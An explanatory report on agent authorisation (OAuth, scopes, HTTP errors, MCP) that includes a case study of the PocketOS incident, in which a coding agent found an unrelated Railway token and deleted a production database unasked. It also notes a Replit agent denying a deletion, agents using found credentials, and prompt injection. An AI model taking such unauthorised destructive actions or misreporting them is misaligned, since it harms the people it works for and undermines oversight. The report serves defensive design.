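# Authorisation and identity for software agents that act on a user's behalf

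## How a program gets permission to act for a person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, edit a file, run a command or make a payment. The model produces only text, so another program, the host, reads its request for a tool, runs the tool and returns the result. Most useful tools reach something that belongs to a person or a company, such as a calendar or a bank account, and the service that holds it restricts which programs can use it. The agent therefore needs a credential, which is a secret or signed object that the service accepts as proof of identity or permission.

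Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may do what it requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. When an agent acts for a user, the service has to authenticate both of them. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, the service must verify that the agent software is what it claims to be. It must also establish who the user is and which permissions the user means to give the agent.

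### One OAuth exchange

The usual way to hand over such permissions is a standard called OAuth. Most people have seen it as the page where a service asks whether an application may see their contacts. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the current version for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. OAuth has four roles. The resource owner is the user. The client is the program requesting access, here the agent's host. The resource server holds the data, here a calendar. The authorization server obtains the user's consent and issues tokens, and it can be the same machine as the resource server.

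Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free afternoon next week, and the agent has never had access to the calendar. The host's developer has already registered it with the authorization server. The exchange then runs like this:

1. The host sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The web address carries the host's identifier, an address to return to, a value that ties the reply to this request, and a scope, which is a named permission such as `calendar.read`.
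2. The user logs in there and sees what the host wants. The host never sees the password. The user agrees.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the host with a short-lived authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The host sends the code straight to the authorization server, without the browser in between, and proves its own identity if it is the sort of program that can keep a secret.
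5. The authorization server replies with an access token, which the host attaches to every request it makes to the calendar.

The detour through a code keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might read it. South adds that OAuth 2.1, the version on which developers of the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to tools) have settled, requires a further check against anyone who intercepts the code. The reply in the last step looks roughly like this:

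```
{
  "access_token": "k3Jw...",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "refresh_token": "9fQz..."
}
```

The lifetime is in seconds, so this token lasts an hour. The authorization server may grant less than the host requested, but it must then list the scope it granted. The refresh token is optional. The host sends it only to the authorization server, never to the calendar, and can use it only to obtain new access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one. The user does not have to be present for this, so an agent can keep working after the user has left, for as long as the authorization server accepts the refresh token.

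### API keys, bearer tokens and least privilege

Many developers skip these steps and paste an API key into a file. An API key is a long string that a service issues to an account holder, and any program that sends it gets the access the key allows. Some services let the holder restrict a key or set an end date, but many keys grant broad access and work until someone deletes them.

Hardt's case for OAuth starts with the problems of giving a program the owner's password. The program has to store the password and gets more access than the job needs, and the owner cannot limit how long that access lasts. Cutting off one program means changing the password for every program that shares it, and a leak from any of them exposes everything the password protects. A shared key with broad powers has the same problems, and such keys are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures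 showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% give agents an identity of their own.

A stolen access token is also dangerous until it expires. It is usually a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the companion standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define this as a token that anyone who possesses it can use, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A thief who copies one from a log, or an agent that finds one in a folder, gets the same access as the program for which the user approved it. To limit the harm from theft, Jones and Hardt want issuers to make tokens expire in an hour or less and to name in each one the service that should accept it. They also want clients to send tokens only over encrypted connections and to keep them out of web addresses, which end up in browser histories and server logs.

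This advice is based on an older rule called least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. If the calendar service checks scopes, a token for `calendar.read` cannot be used to delete an appointment, whatever goes wrong in the program that holds it. How well the rule works depends on how narrow the service's scopes are. If the service offers a single scope for the whole calendar, the user has to grant access to the whole calendar. But narrower scopes can make consent pages much longer. In *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a working draft submitted to the IETF and not a standard, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a house with hundreds of connected devices, where a precise consent page would run to thousands of lines. They also note that a scope is all or nothing. It can let an agent download papers from a database, but there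 is no standard way for it to set a limit of a hundred papers an hour.

### Refusals and faults

When a request to a web service fails, the service returns a three-digit status code, and two of these codes often come up with credentials. The IETF standard *HTTP Semantics* defines 401 to mean that the request lacks valid credentials, because the token is missing, expired or otherwise invalid. The official label, "Unauthorized", is misleading, since the problem is with authentication. Code 403, "Forbidden", means that the server understood the request but refuses to carry it out. In the simplest case, the server has accepted the caller's identity but does not permit the action.

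Jones and Hardt attach a more specific OAuth error to each code. A 401 comes with `invalid_token`, and the client may fetch a new token and try again. A 403 comes with `insufficient_scope`, and the server may name the scope that the request needs. In the calendar example, the agent's first request after the hour is up returns a 401, so the host uses its refresh token to get a new access token and carries on. If the agent tries to add an appointment, it gets a 403, and a new read-only token won't help. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, tells them to expect the same request to fail the same way again.

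For an agent, whether a failure is a refusal or a fault matters more than the specific error code. A refusal means that a rule forbids the action, while a fault means that the action is permitted but something broke. HTTP reserves codes from 500 upwards for server faults, and a 503, which signals overload or maintenance, can include a suggested waiting time. OAuth makes the same distinction on the consent page, where `access_denied` means that the user or the authorization server refused the request and `temporarily_unavailable` means that the authorization server is too busy to respond.

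After a fault, the program should wait, renew the token if it has expired, and retry. After a refusal, it should stop and tell the user, or ask the user for wider permission at that moment, which is called step-up authorisation. A program that mistakes a refusal for a fault will keep trying, or will try to get round the rule. If it mistakes a fault for a refusal, it will drop work that the user approved, or send the user to a consent page for a permission it already has.

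The error codes do not always distinguish a fault from a refusal. For example, `invalid_token` covers both expired and revoked tokens. An expired token is closer to a fault, because the user's permission may still stand even though the proof of it has expired. Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission before it would have expired, is a refusal. The host can check whether the permission still stands by using the refresh token to request a new access token. If the authorization server issues one, the permission still stands. If it will not, the host has to go back to the user.

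A 404 ("Not Found") error is ambiguous because the IETF's HTTP standard lets a server send it instead of a 403 ("Forbidden") to hide that a resource exists. An agent without permission to see a file may therefore conclude that the file doesn't exist and create a second one. The standard recommends that servers explain an error and state whether it is temporary or permanent, but it doesn't require them to do either.

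### The confused deputy

Some misuse produces no error, because the program has a valid credential and the action is within its permissions. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) and is set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

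The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct at first and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler a new permission. Checking file names would not have helped much, since customers had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon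 needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would pass a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass it as the output file.

An agent that reads email is open to the same misuse. A sender can put instructions in a message, and the model may follow them with the user's permissions. This attack is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority, and they conclude that each tool call needs its own check when the agent makes it. The agent's case is in one respect worse than the compiler's, because a language model receives the user's request and the sender's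 email as text in the same input, whereas the compiler kept the customer's file name and its own statistics in separate parts of its code.

### What changes when the client is an agent

OAuth was developed around programs whose developers had fixed their behaviour in advance, so that pressing a button did one thing. South contrasts these with an agent that receives a forwarded email thread, or a scanned invoice with a spoken remark, and has to work out what the user wants and how much authority the user has delegated. Because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, nobody can confidently list the necessary scopes beforehand. The user can grant broad permissions at the start, which gives up least privilege, or approve each permission as it is needed. South expects the second option to bring users thousands of requests and teach them to approve by reflex.

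The user may also be away when the agent needs permission. Chen and colleagues give the invented example of a woman who asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. By Tuesday afternoon the assistant has found a park, and she receives a consent page requesting `parks.book` and `calendar.write`. Nothing on the page connects the request to Monday's conversation, so it could just as well be a phishing attempt. She can grant or deny the request, but she can't ask which park it is or what it costs. OAuth has no standard way to carry the reason for a request from the agent to the consent page. It didn't need one when users were approving things they had started seconds earlier. South considers the existing framework good enough when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user is present, but weaker as tasks cross organisations or run unattended.

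Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies an agent's identity cannot guarantee how the agent will act.

Agents and conventional programs differ most after a failure. A conventional calendar program that receives a 403 (forbidden) response does whatever its developer wrote for that case, usually showing an error message. An agent's host passes the 403 to the model as text, and the model picks the next step. It may ask the user, try a different tool, or try a different key from a file it can access. Under the IETF's rule for a 403, a client should not automatically repeat the request with the same credentials but may repeat it with new or different ones. This is reasonable for a person who has logged in to the wrong account, but the rule doesn't restrict where the other credentials come from.

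## PocketOS: a credential error that ended in a deleted database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent ran into a credential problem, looked for another credential, and used the one it found to delete PocketOS's live database. PocketOS is a small business whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

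The fullest account of the deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an article that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened the afternoon before, and he calls 23 April "the day before our incident". The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives 24 April. Some reports get the date wrong, such as Leib's (2026) ABC News article, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, which implies that the deletion happened on Saturday.

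### Nine seconds

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before releasing them to production, the live version. It hit what Crane calls a credential mismatch. He doesn't say which credential failed, or what rejected it. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a storage disk attached to a service.

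For that it needed a Railway token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. The agent then sent a request to Railway's API from the command line, with the token in the header and this instruction in the body:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
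```

In GraphQL, the query language that Railway's API uses, a mutation is a request that changes something. Railway's server accepted the token and took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production data, along with Railway's backups of it. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

Within ten minutes Crane appealed publicly to Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, who replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had a record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

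### A domain token that could delete a database

Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes. He complains that Railway gave no warning when he created it, that users cannot limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is in effect "root", the administrator account with full powers. Railway replied the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's set of projects) and for one project, and OAuth for outside applications. Users can narrow a project token to a single environment. Crane's token had account scope, the broadest. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but the process did not make the choice obvious.

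Each of them is partly right. Railway let users limit a token to one environment, but it offered no token that could only change domains. *Empty Pockets*, a column on the programming-disaster site The Daily WTF, describes an attempt to create a narrower token. Even a project token could do anything within its environment, so a token for changing production domains could also delete production volumes. The narrowest token available for Crane's task might therefore not have prevented the deletion.

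Another customer, mariocodesforfun, had asked on Railway's forum whether a token could be read-only and learned that tokens inherit the user's own access (*API Token Read Only Access*). In December 2026 Railway's *Public API* documentation still listed account, workspace and project tokens, but no permissions for individual operations. Railway offers finer control for applications that connect through OAuth, which can have viewer, member or admin access.

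The token was also long-lived and stored in a file that the agent could read. Because it was a bearer token, anyone who had it could use it. It was left over from an earlier domain change, so if it had lasted only an hour, as Jones and Hardt advise, it would have expired before the agent found it. A Railway API token normally works until someone deletes it by hand, although *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Railway invalidated every user's sessions and tokens after an unrelated attack in October.

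The token also bypassed the separation between staging and production. Railway keeps environments separate, and Abdelwahab says that an action in one doesn't affect another, but an account token works in every environment its owner can use. The volume's identifier didn't help either, because neither a person nor a model can tell from a string like `3d2c42fb` what is on the disk.

### No confirmation and no undo

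Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the operation by text message or email. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud providers' APIs treat valid credentials as sufficient proof of the caller's intent. Railway's API likewise ran a mutation once an authenticated caller sent it, behaviour that automated deployment scripts rely on.

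On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, several commenters argued that an agent would answer "yes" to a confirmation prompt, or look up the second call if the API required two. They wanted narrower permissions instead. Their objection applies to typing the volume's name, which an agent can do as easily as a person, but not to confirming through a message to the owner's phone, unless the agent can read that too. Crane wrote in the thread that all destructive actions should require a human. Another commenter replied that there would then be no reason to include those actions in an API, since nobody could automate them.

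The check could also have come from Cursor. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, and that his own project rules were in force. He concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. The Daily WTF reads Cursor's documentation as saying that, for tools from other companies, the only protection is that a person must approve each action. It adds that users can switch this off, and supposes that PocketOS did. That is a guess, and it may concern the wrong feature, since the agent used an ordinary shell command and not one of Railway's packaged tools. Crane does not say in his article whether he had let Cursor run shell commands without asking, which would settle the question.

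Railway's dashboard already let users recover a deleted volume for 48 hours, but deletion through the API took effect immediately. A person using the dashboard therefore had more protection than a script or an agent using the API.

### Were the backups in the same volume?

Crane accuses Railway of storing a volume's backups inside the volume, based on a line in its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". That line shows that the backups disappear along with the volume, but not where Railway keeps them. The Daily WTF doubts that they are on the same disk. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but Railway also held offsite disaster backups, as it does for every customer.

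Railway later restored the data, so some copy had survived. But Crane could not access it, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The warning was still on Railway's *Backups* page in December 2026. In a separate guide to its databases, Railway tells customers to use logical dumps, which are exports of a database's contents, to guard against the loss of a volume.

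### Who was to blame

Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup-architecture failure. Many readers thought he should have blamed PocketOS too. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported for the French site Numerama that online opinion had gone against him. The Daily WTF blames PocketOS for leaving a key unsecured and for trusting one provider with both its live data and its backups. It takes the three-month-old copy as a sign that PocketOS had once kept backups elsewhere and then stopped.

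Crane later conceded part of this. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He did not think this excused his suppliers, and compared their safeguards to airbags that a driver has paid for but that turn out not to exist.

In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that was "granted" a fully permissioned token and called an old endpoint with no delay on deletions. "Granted" is wrong, because Crane and Abdelwahab both say the agent found the token on the user's machine. PocketOS had left the token in a file the agent could reach, but had never decided to let an agent delete volumes. Railway's server could not distinguish this from a deliberate grant of permission.

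Crane also overstates his case when he warns readers off Railway's remote server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) because, he says, it uses the authorisation model that had just failed him. When Railway (2026) launched the server on 17 April, it connected agents through OAuth and let users choose which workspaces and projects to share. The agent that deleted the database did not use this server.

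### The written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply opened by quoting a rule against guessing, in capitals and with an expletive. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

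The model's answer to Crane is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The rules were already in the text the model was working from when Crane asked his question, and The Daily WTF argues that the model needed nothing more to produce a plausible list of the ones it had broken. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model's explanation comes from a separate computation, run after the decision. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever drove the decision, and it may just build a likely story from the outcome. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models tend to go along with the user, and Crane asked his question just after losing his database.

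*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows that a model can often criticise its own reasoning and still have poor judgement. Six models matched three handwritten exam answers to the ages and sexes of their writers, then explained their choices after seeing the correct matches. Of one model's 114 explanations, 68 identified stereotyping in its own choices. That model had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest confidence. The experiment used only three short texts, and its task was very different from running servers.

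However, a strong model's explanation may carry some information about what it relied on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models were better at it. The study still warns against treating such explanations as direct access to a model's reasoning.

The confession also matches the events poorly. The one rule it quotes at length forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, but the agent ran no git command and applied the rule to a database only afterwards. In the text that Crane reproduces, the agent never mentions searching for a token or using one created for another purpose, the step that made the deletion possible. Anyone who relied on the confession to prevent a repeat would write a stricter rule about guessing and leave the token where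 the agent found it.

A denial would have been no better evidence. According to *Would AI Lie to You?* in Communications of the ACM, an agent from the coding company Replit erased a live database in 2025 and then denied it. In either case, a log of the files the agent opened and the commands it ran can establish what happened, but not why.

### Recovery, and what Railway changed

Cooper contacted Crane on Sunday, and both men say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

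Railway then brought the API into line with the dashboard. In *Changelog #0288*, published on 1 May, it announced that volume deletions over the API were now soft deletions, which the user can undo for 48 hours while Railway keeps the data. It also delayed backup deletion. Abdelwahab promised another look at how users choose a token's scope.

Under the new rule, the agent's request would still have succeeded, and PocketOS would probably still have gone offline. But Crane noticed within minutes and would have had two days to undo the deletion. A company that lost a volume on Friday evening and didn't notice until Monday would be too late. Preventing the deletion would have required keeping the agent from holding a token that worked on production.

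| Safeguard | Effect on the deletion of 24 April | Position at Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion in the API | Reversible for 48 hours | Added after the incident |
| Token for domain changes only | Prevented | Not among the token types listed in December 2026 |
| Token for staging only | Prevented, if production did not share the volume | Available before the incident |
| Short-lived token, with no lasting secret on disk | Prevented by this route | Available through OAuth before the incident |
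| Approval on the owner's phone | Prevented, if the owner refused | Proposed by Crane |
| Recent database dump kept elsewhere | Reversible, apart from data newer than the dump | Left to the customer |

Abdelwahab presents the remote MCP server's short-lived tokens as part of the solution, but the server had already been available for a week when the agent deleted the volume. By December 2026, Railway was instead recommending by default a connection that reuses the login of its command-line program, with OAuth for clients that cannot run that program. This keeps lasting Railway credentials out of the editor's settings, but the login session is still stored on the user's machine, where an agent with access to the files might find it.

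Confirmation is still largely up to the client. The remote server labels destructive tools, and a client that acts on this label will prompt the user. A version that runs on the user's machine shows a preview and then requires the value `confirm: true`, which an agent can supply itself.

### What the agent should have done first

When the first credential failed, the agent's only information was that something in staging had rejected it. The cause might have been a fault, such as an expired password or a typing error, or a refusal, if somebody had withdrawn access on purpose. Neither would have justified deleting a disk. Error messages don't always distinguish a fault from a refusal. Railway's own API reports a denied request with the code `INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR`, which it also uses for unexpected breakdowns, and with an HTTP status of 200, which normally means success. Only the message "Not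 Authorized" identifies the refusal.

The safe course was for the agent to stop, report which credential had failed and in which environment, and ask Crane what to do. It could first have used its existing access to compare the staging settings, as long as it changed nothing. If a database password had failed, for instance, the agent could have told Crane that staging had rejected the password in a particular settings file, and asked whether someone had replaced it. If it thought deleting a volume would help, it could have named the volume and asked whether to delete it.

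Finding a token that works does not show that the user meant it for the task. Crane knew what his token was for, so the agent could have asked him. Anthropic has also logged one of its own agents searching for other tokens, and researchers have measured how often agents use credentials they come across. An agent that finds a credential this way should leave it unused and tell the user where it is, so that the user can revoke or move it.

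## The Model Context Protocol: expired tokens and missing permissions

When PocketOS's agent hit a credential error, the model chose to look for another token. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), if a service rejects a token or requires a wider permission, its reply includes the information the host needs to obtain a new token or the wider permission. Ordinary code in the host can do this without involving the model.

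MCP is a shared format for connecting models to tools. A host, such as a chat application or a code editor, runs one or more MCP clients. Each client connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as reading a file or looking up an order. Some servers run on the user's machine, while others run on the internet and usually belong to the company whose data they serve. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building clients and servers, after a fourfold rise that year.

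Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July 2026, applies OAuth to servers that clients reach over the web. The MCP server is the resource server and the MCP client is the OAuth client. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these relationships may cross organisational boundaries.

### From a server's address to a token

A user may paste in the address of a server that the host has never dealt with, so the host first has to find out who issues tokens for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) sets out how:

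1. The client sends a request without a token. The server replies with a 401, usually with the address of a metadata document in a header called `WWW-Authenticate`. If the address is missing, the client tries standard locations on the server.
2. The metadata document lists one or more authorization servers, and the client picks one.
3. The client fetches that authorization server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and for obtaining tokens. The issuer named in the document must match the one the client was looking for, or the client must discard the document.
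4. The client identifies itself and opens the user's browser, where the user logs in and consents.
5. The client exchanges the resulting code for an access token.

During discovery, the client fetches addresses supplied by a server it has no reason to trust yet. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server could give an address inside the client's own network, such as the one where cloud machines get their credentials. It recommends that clients require encrypted connections and block private addresses.

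The July version also added a check before the last step. A client that uses many authorization servers may encounter a dishonest one, whose operator can trick the client into handing over a code that an honest server issued. The client must therefore record which issuer it chose and compare it with the `iss` value in the reply, if there is one. Authorization servers "should" include that value but don't have to, so the check cannot protect users of an honest server that leaves it out. A later version is expected to make the value compulsory.

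### Which client is asking

In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers each program with each authorization server in advance. The Model Context Protocol project considers this impossible at its scale, since any client may connect to any server. Under the project's *Client Registration* (2026), a client should use an existing registration if it has one, and otherwise a client ID metadata document, a small file that the client's developer publishes at a web address. That address identifies the client, and the file gives the client's name and the addresses to which the authorization server may return the user. The authorization server fetches the file, checks it and shows the user a consent page.

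Clients can still use the older alternative of registering themselves automatically, but the July version deprecates it. If neither method is available, the client prompts the user to enter the registration details by hand.

A metadata document proves control of a web domain, but many agents run on a laptop and receive the authorization code at `localhost`, an address that means "this machine". An attacker's program on the same laptop can present a well-known client's document, listen at `localhost` and collect the code, while the consent page shows the well-known name. MCP requires authorization servers to display the host name of the return address clearly, and recommends an extra warning when that address is only `localhost`. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers*, a guide for developers connecting servers to Claude, also recommends that the page show the domain that hosts the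 document as well as the client's name, which its developer can set to anything.

An attacker may also be able to bypass the consent page. Some MCP servers are front ends to another company's service and use one fixed identity there for all their clients. Once a user has consented, the other company may set a browser cookie and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register a client with the front end and send the user a link. When the user opens it, no consent page appears, and the front end sends its authorisation code to the attacker. MCP's security guidance classes this as a confused deputy problem and requires the front end to get the user's consent for each client before forwarding the user to the other company.

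### One token, one server

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so MCP restricts where each token works. The client must send a `resource` parameter containing the MCP server's address when it asks for the user's consent and again when it collects the token. The authorization server can then record that address as the token's audience, meaning the service that should accept it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every MCP server to check each token and reject any that was not issued for that server.

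Suppose a user connects an agent to a company calendar and a travel-planning server, and both rely on the same authorization server. The travel server receives a valid token with every call. If the calendar accepted any token from that authorization server, whoever ran the travel server could use the token to read the calendar. An audience check prevents this because the calendar rejects tokens that weren't issued for it, even if both servers use the same scope names.

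An MCP server must not forward the client's token to another service. If the travel server needs an airline's booking system, it has to get a separate token from the airline's authorization server. If it forwarded the client's token instead, its requests would appear in the airline's logs to come from someone else. The airline might also assume that the travel server had already checked the token. If the travel server hadn't, a thief with a stolen token could use it as a relay.

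All this depends on the authorization server supporting the parameter, which clients must send even if it has no effect. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that MCP has required the parameter since June 2025 but that many implementers still omit both the parameter and the audience check.

### A read, then a write

Suppose a user asks an agent to read some meeting notes on a remote file server and then save a summary beside them. The client has no token when it first tries to read. The server replies as follows, with the address of the metadata document shortened:

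```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="...",
                         scope="files:read"
```

The client finds the authorization server and requests `files:read`, because a scope named in the 401 takes priority over any other list. The user consents, and the client repeats the call with its new token in a header:

```
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
```

The agent reads the notes, writes its summary and tries to save it. The token is valid but too narrow:

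```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="...",
                         error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write",
                         error_description="Saving this file needs write permission"
```

The client now combines the scopes it requested earlier with the one in the challenge, and starts a new authorisation with this value:

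```
scope=files:read files:write
```

This is called step-up authorisation. If the user agrees, the client receives a token that covers both scopes and retries the write. The server should name every scope the operation needs in a single challenge, so that the user doesn't have to approve them one at a time.

The write may still fail. For instance, the folder's owner may have made it read-only, which no scope can change. The Model Context Protocol sets no exact retry limit, but clients should retry "no more than a few times" and then treat the failure as permanent. They should also track their attempts for each resource and operation, so that the agent doesn't send the user back to the same consent page each time it retries.

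If the token expires between the read and the write, the server must reply with a 401 instead, and the client can try to renew the token without asking the user for wider permission. A 403 without the `insufficient_scope` label gives the client no way to recover, and according to Anthropic's guide, Claude treats it as final.

In Claude, a 401 produces a "Connect" card in the conversation. The user logs in through a pop-up window, and Claude repeats the same tool call. The model never has to choose a credential. But this works only if the server refuses with an HTTP error code. If it sends a 200, the code for success, with an error message such as "Please sign in", Claude passes the text to the model as the tool's result and shows no card. The model then decides what to do, as it did at PocketOS.

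### Refresh tokens and clients without a user

A client must not assume that it will get a refresh token, since the authorization server decides whether to issue one. If the authorization server advertises the `offline_access` scope, the client may request it to signal that it wants a refresh token. MCP servers should leave that scope out of their challenges, because reading a file or calendar does not require a refresh token. Without a refresh token, the user has to authorise the client again when the access token expires, which matters most in long tasks.

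For public clients, which cannot store a secret securely, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. A stolen copy is then less likely to keep working, but a client that fails to save the replacement loses access.

Refreshing does not help after an `insufficient_scope` error, because a refresh token cannot widen the client's permissions.

Under MCP, a client that gets that error while acting for a user should attempt the step-up. A client acting on its own behalf, such as a nightly program that copies records between two company systems, may attempt it or give up at once. Such a program obtains its token with its own credentials, and there may be nobody at a browser to approve the request. Somebody has to change its permissions in advance, so it is often better for the program to stop and report the error clearly.

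### Scopes that only accumulate

The rule about combining scopes is recent. The November 2025 version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) introduced step-by-step consent but left it unclear who should keep track of earlier permissions. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes what happened when the API software company WunderGraph tested it with the official TypeScript example client.

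WunderGraph's server had one tool for listing employees, which needed `employees:read`, and another for updating an employee's mood, which needed `employees:write`. The client connected with the read scope and listed the employees. When it tried the update, the server requested the write scope, and the client obtained a new token with only that scope. The next request needed the read scope, so the client obtained another token and lost the write scope. This repeated in an endless loop, with the browser opening for consent each time. The cause was a single line in the client's code that replaced the old scope instead of adding the new one to it.

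Under the November text, servers were expected to repeat the user's existing scopes in each challenge. Soormally objected that a challenge should describe what the operation needs, as in the bearer-token standard, and that a server would otherwise have to examine what each client already held. He asked the MCP project to make clients responsible for keeping track of existing scopes instead. The July version does this, and Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the change as a clarification. The change fits the rest of that release, which removed sessions from the protocol so that any copy of a server can answer any request.

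Combining scopes prevents the loop and spares users from approving the same permission twice, but the step-up procedure only adds scopes. A user who approves `files:write` for one summary on Monday may still have an agent with write access on Thursday, when it only needs to read. Anyone who steals the token on Thursday can write too. MCP's security guidance lists these risks of broad tokens, and adds that revoking one interrupts everything that depends on it. OAuth lets a client request fewer scopes when it next refreshes its token, but the step-up rules don't include this step.

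The wording creates another problem, because the client combines the new scope with those it previously *requested*, which may include some that the user or the authorization server refused. Suppose a client asked for `files:read` and `files:delete`, and the user granted only the first. When the agent later needs `files:write`, a client that follows the procedure literally will ask for `files:delete` again. Elsewhere the specification refers to scopes previously *granted*, which is the safer reading because a request to save a file should not make the user decide again whether to allow deletion.

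Servers can also widen tokens. MCP's security guidance recommends that a challenge include related scopes that are often needed together, and permits scopes that the server expects the client to need soon. Yet it also tells servers to make their challenges precise, and lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a common mistake. Bundling permission to read and write the same notes is probably harmless, but permission to delete them is worth a separate prompt.

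If the server's 401 response names no scopes, the client's first authorization request includes every scope in the server's metadata. According to the guidance, a general-purpose client lacks the information to judge which scopes matter, so the choice is left to the authorization server and the user. This works if the server's developer has kept the list short, as intended under MCP. Otherwise, the user has to consider a long list of scopes before the agent has done anything.

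### A scope challenge does not prove that a person is there

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool named `delete_production_database`. The user granted the scope `admin:write` three hours earlier. The token is valid, has the right audience and covers the operation, so nothing prompts the server to send a challenge. Step-up authorisation checks whether the client has a permission, not whether the user is at the keyboard or would approve this deletion.

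Even when the server sends a challenge, the client may answer it without involving a person. Companies can configure Claude so that a 401 triggers a token exchange through their own login system, without prompting the user. This is convenient for employees whose access the company has already approved, but it means that a server cannot treat a new token as evidence that someone has just looked at the request.

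A separate standard, RFC 9470, covers what WorkOS calls authentication step-up. It lets a server reply that the user's last login is too old or too weak, and state a maximum age. The client then has to get the user to log in again. MCP has not adopted RFC 9470, so its servers have no common way to demand a new login. WorkOS warns that a client that responds to such a demand by requesting wider scopes would be increasing its own powers when the server lacks good evidence that anyone is watching.

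WorkOS has a commercial interest in the gap because it sells software for such logins, but it reads the MCP rules correctly. It recommends a separate approval in the browser, tied to the user, a fresh login and the exact operation, including its arguments. Otherwise an agent could get approval to delete a test file and use that approval to delete something else.

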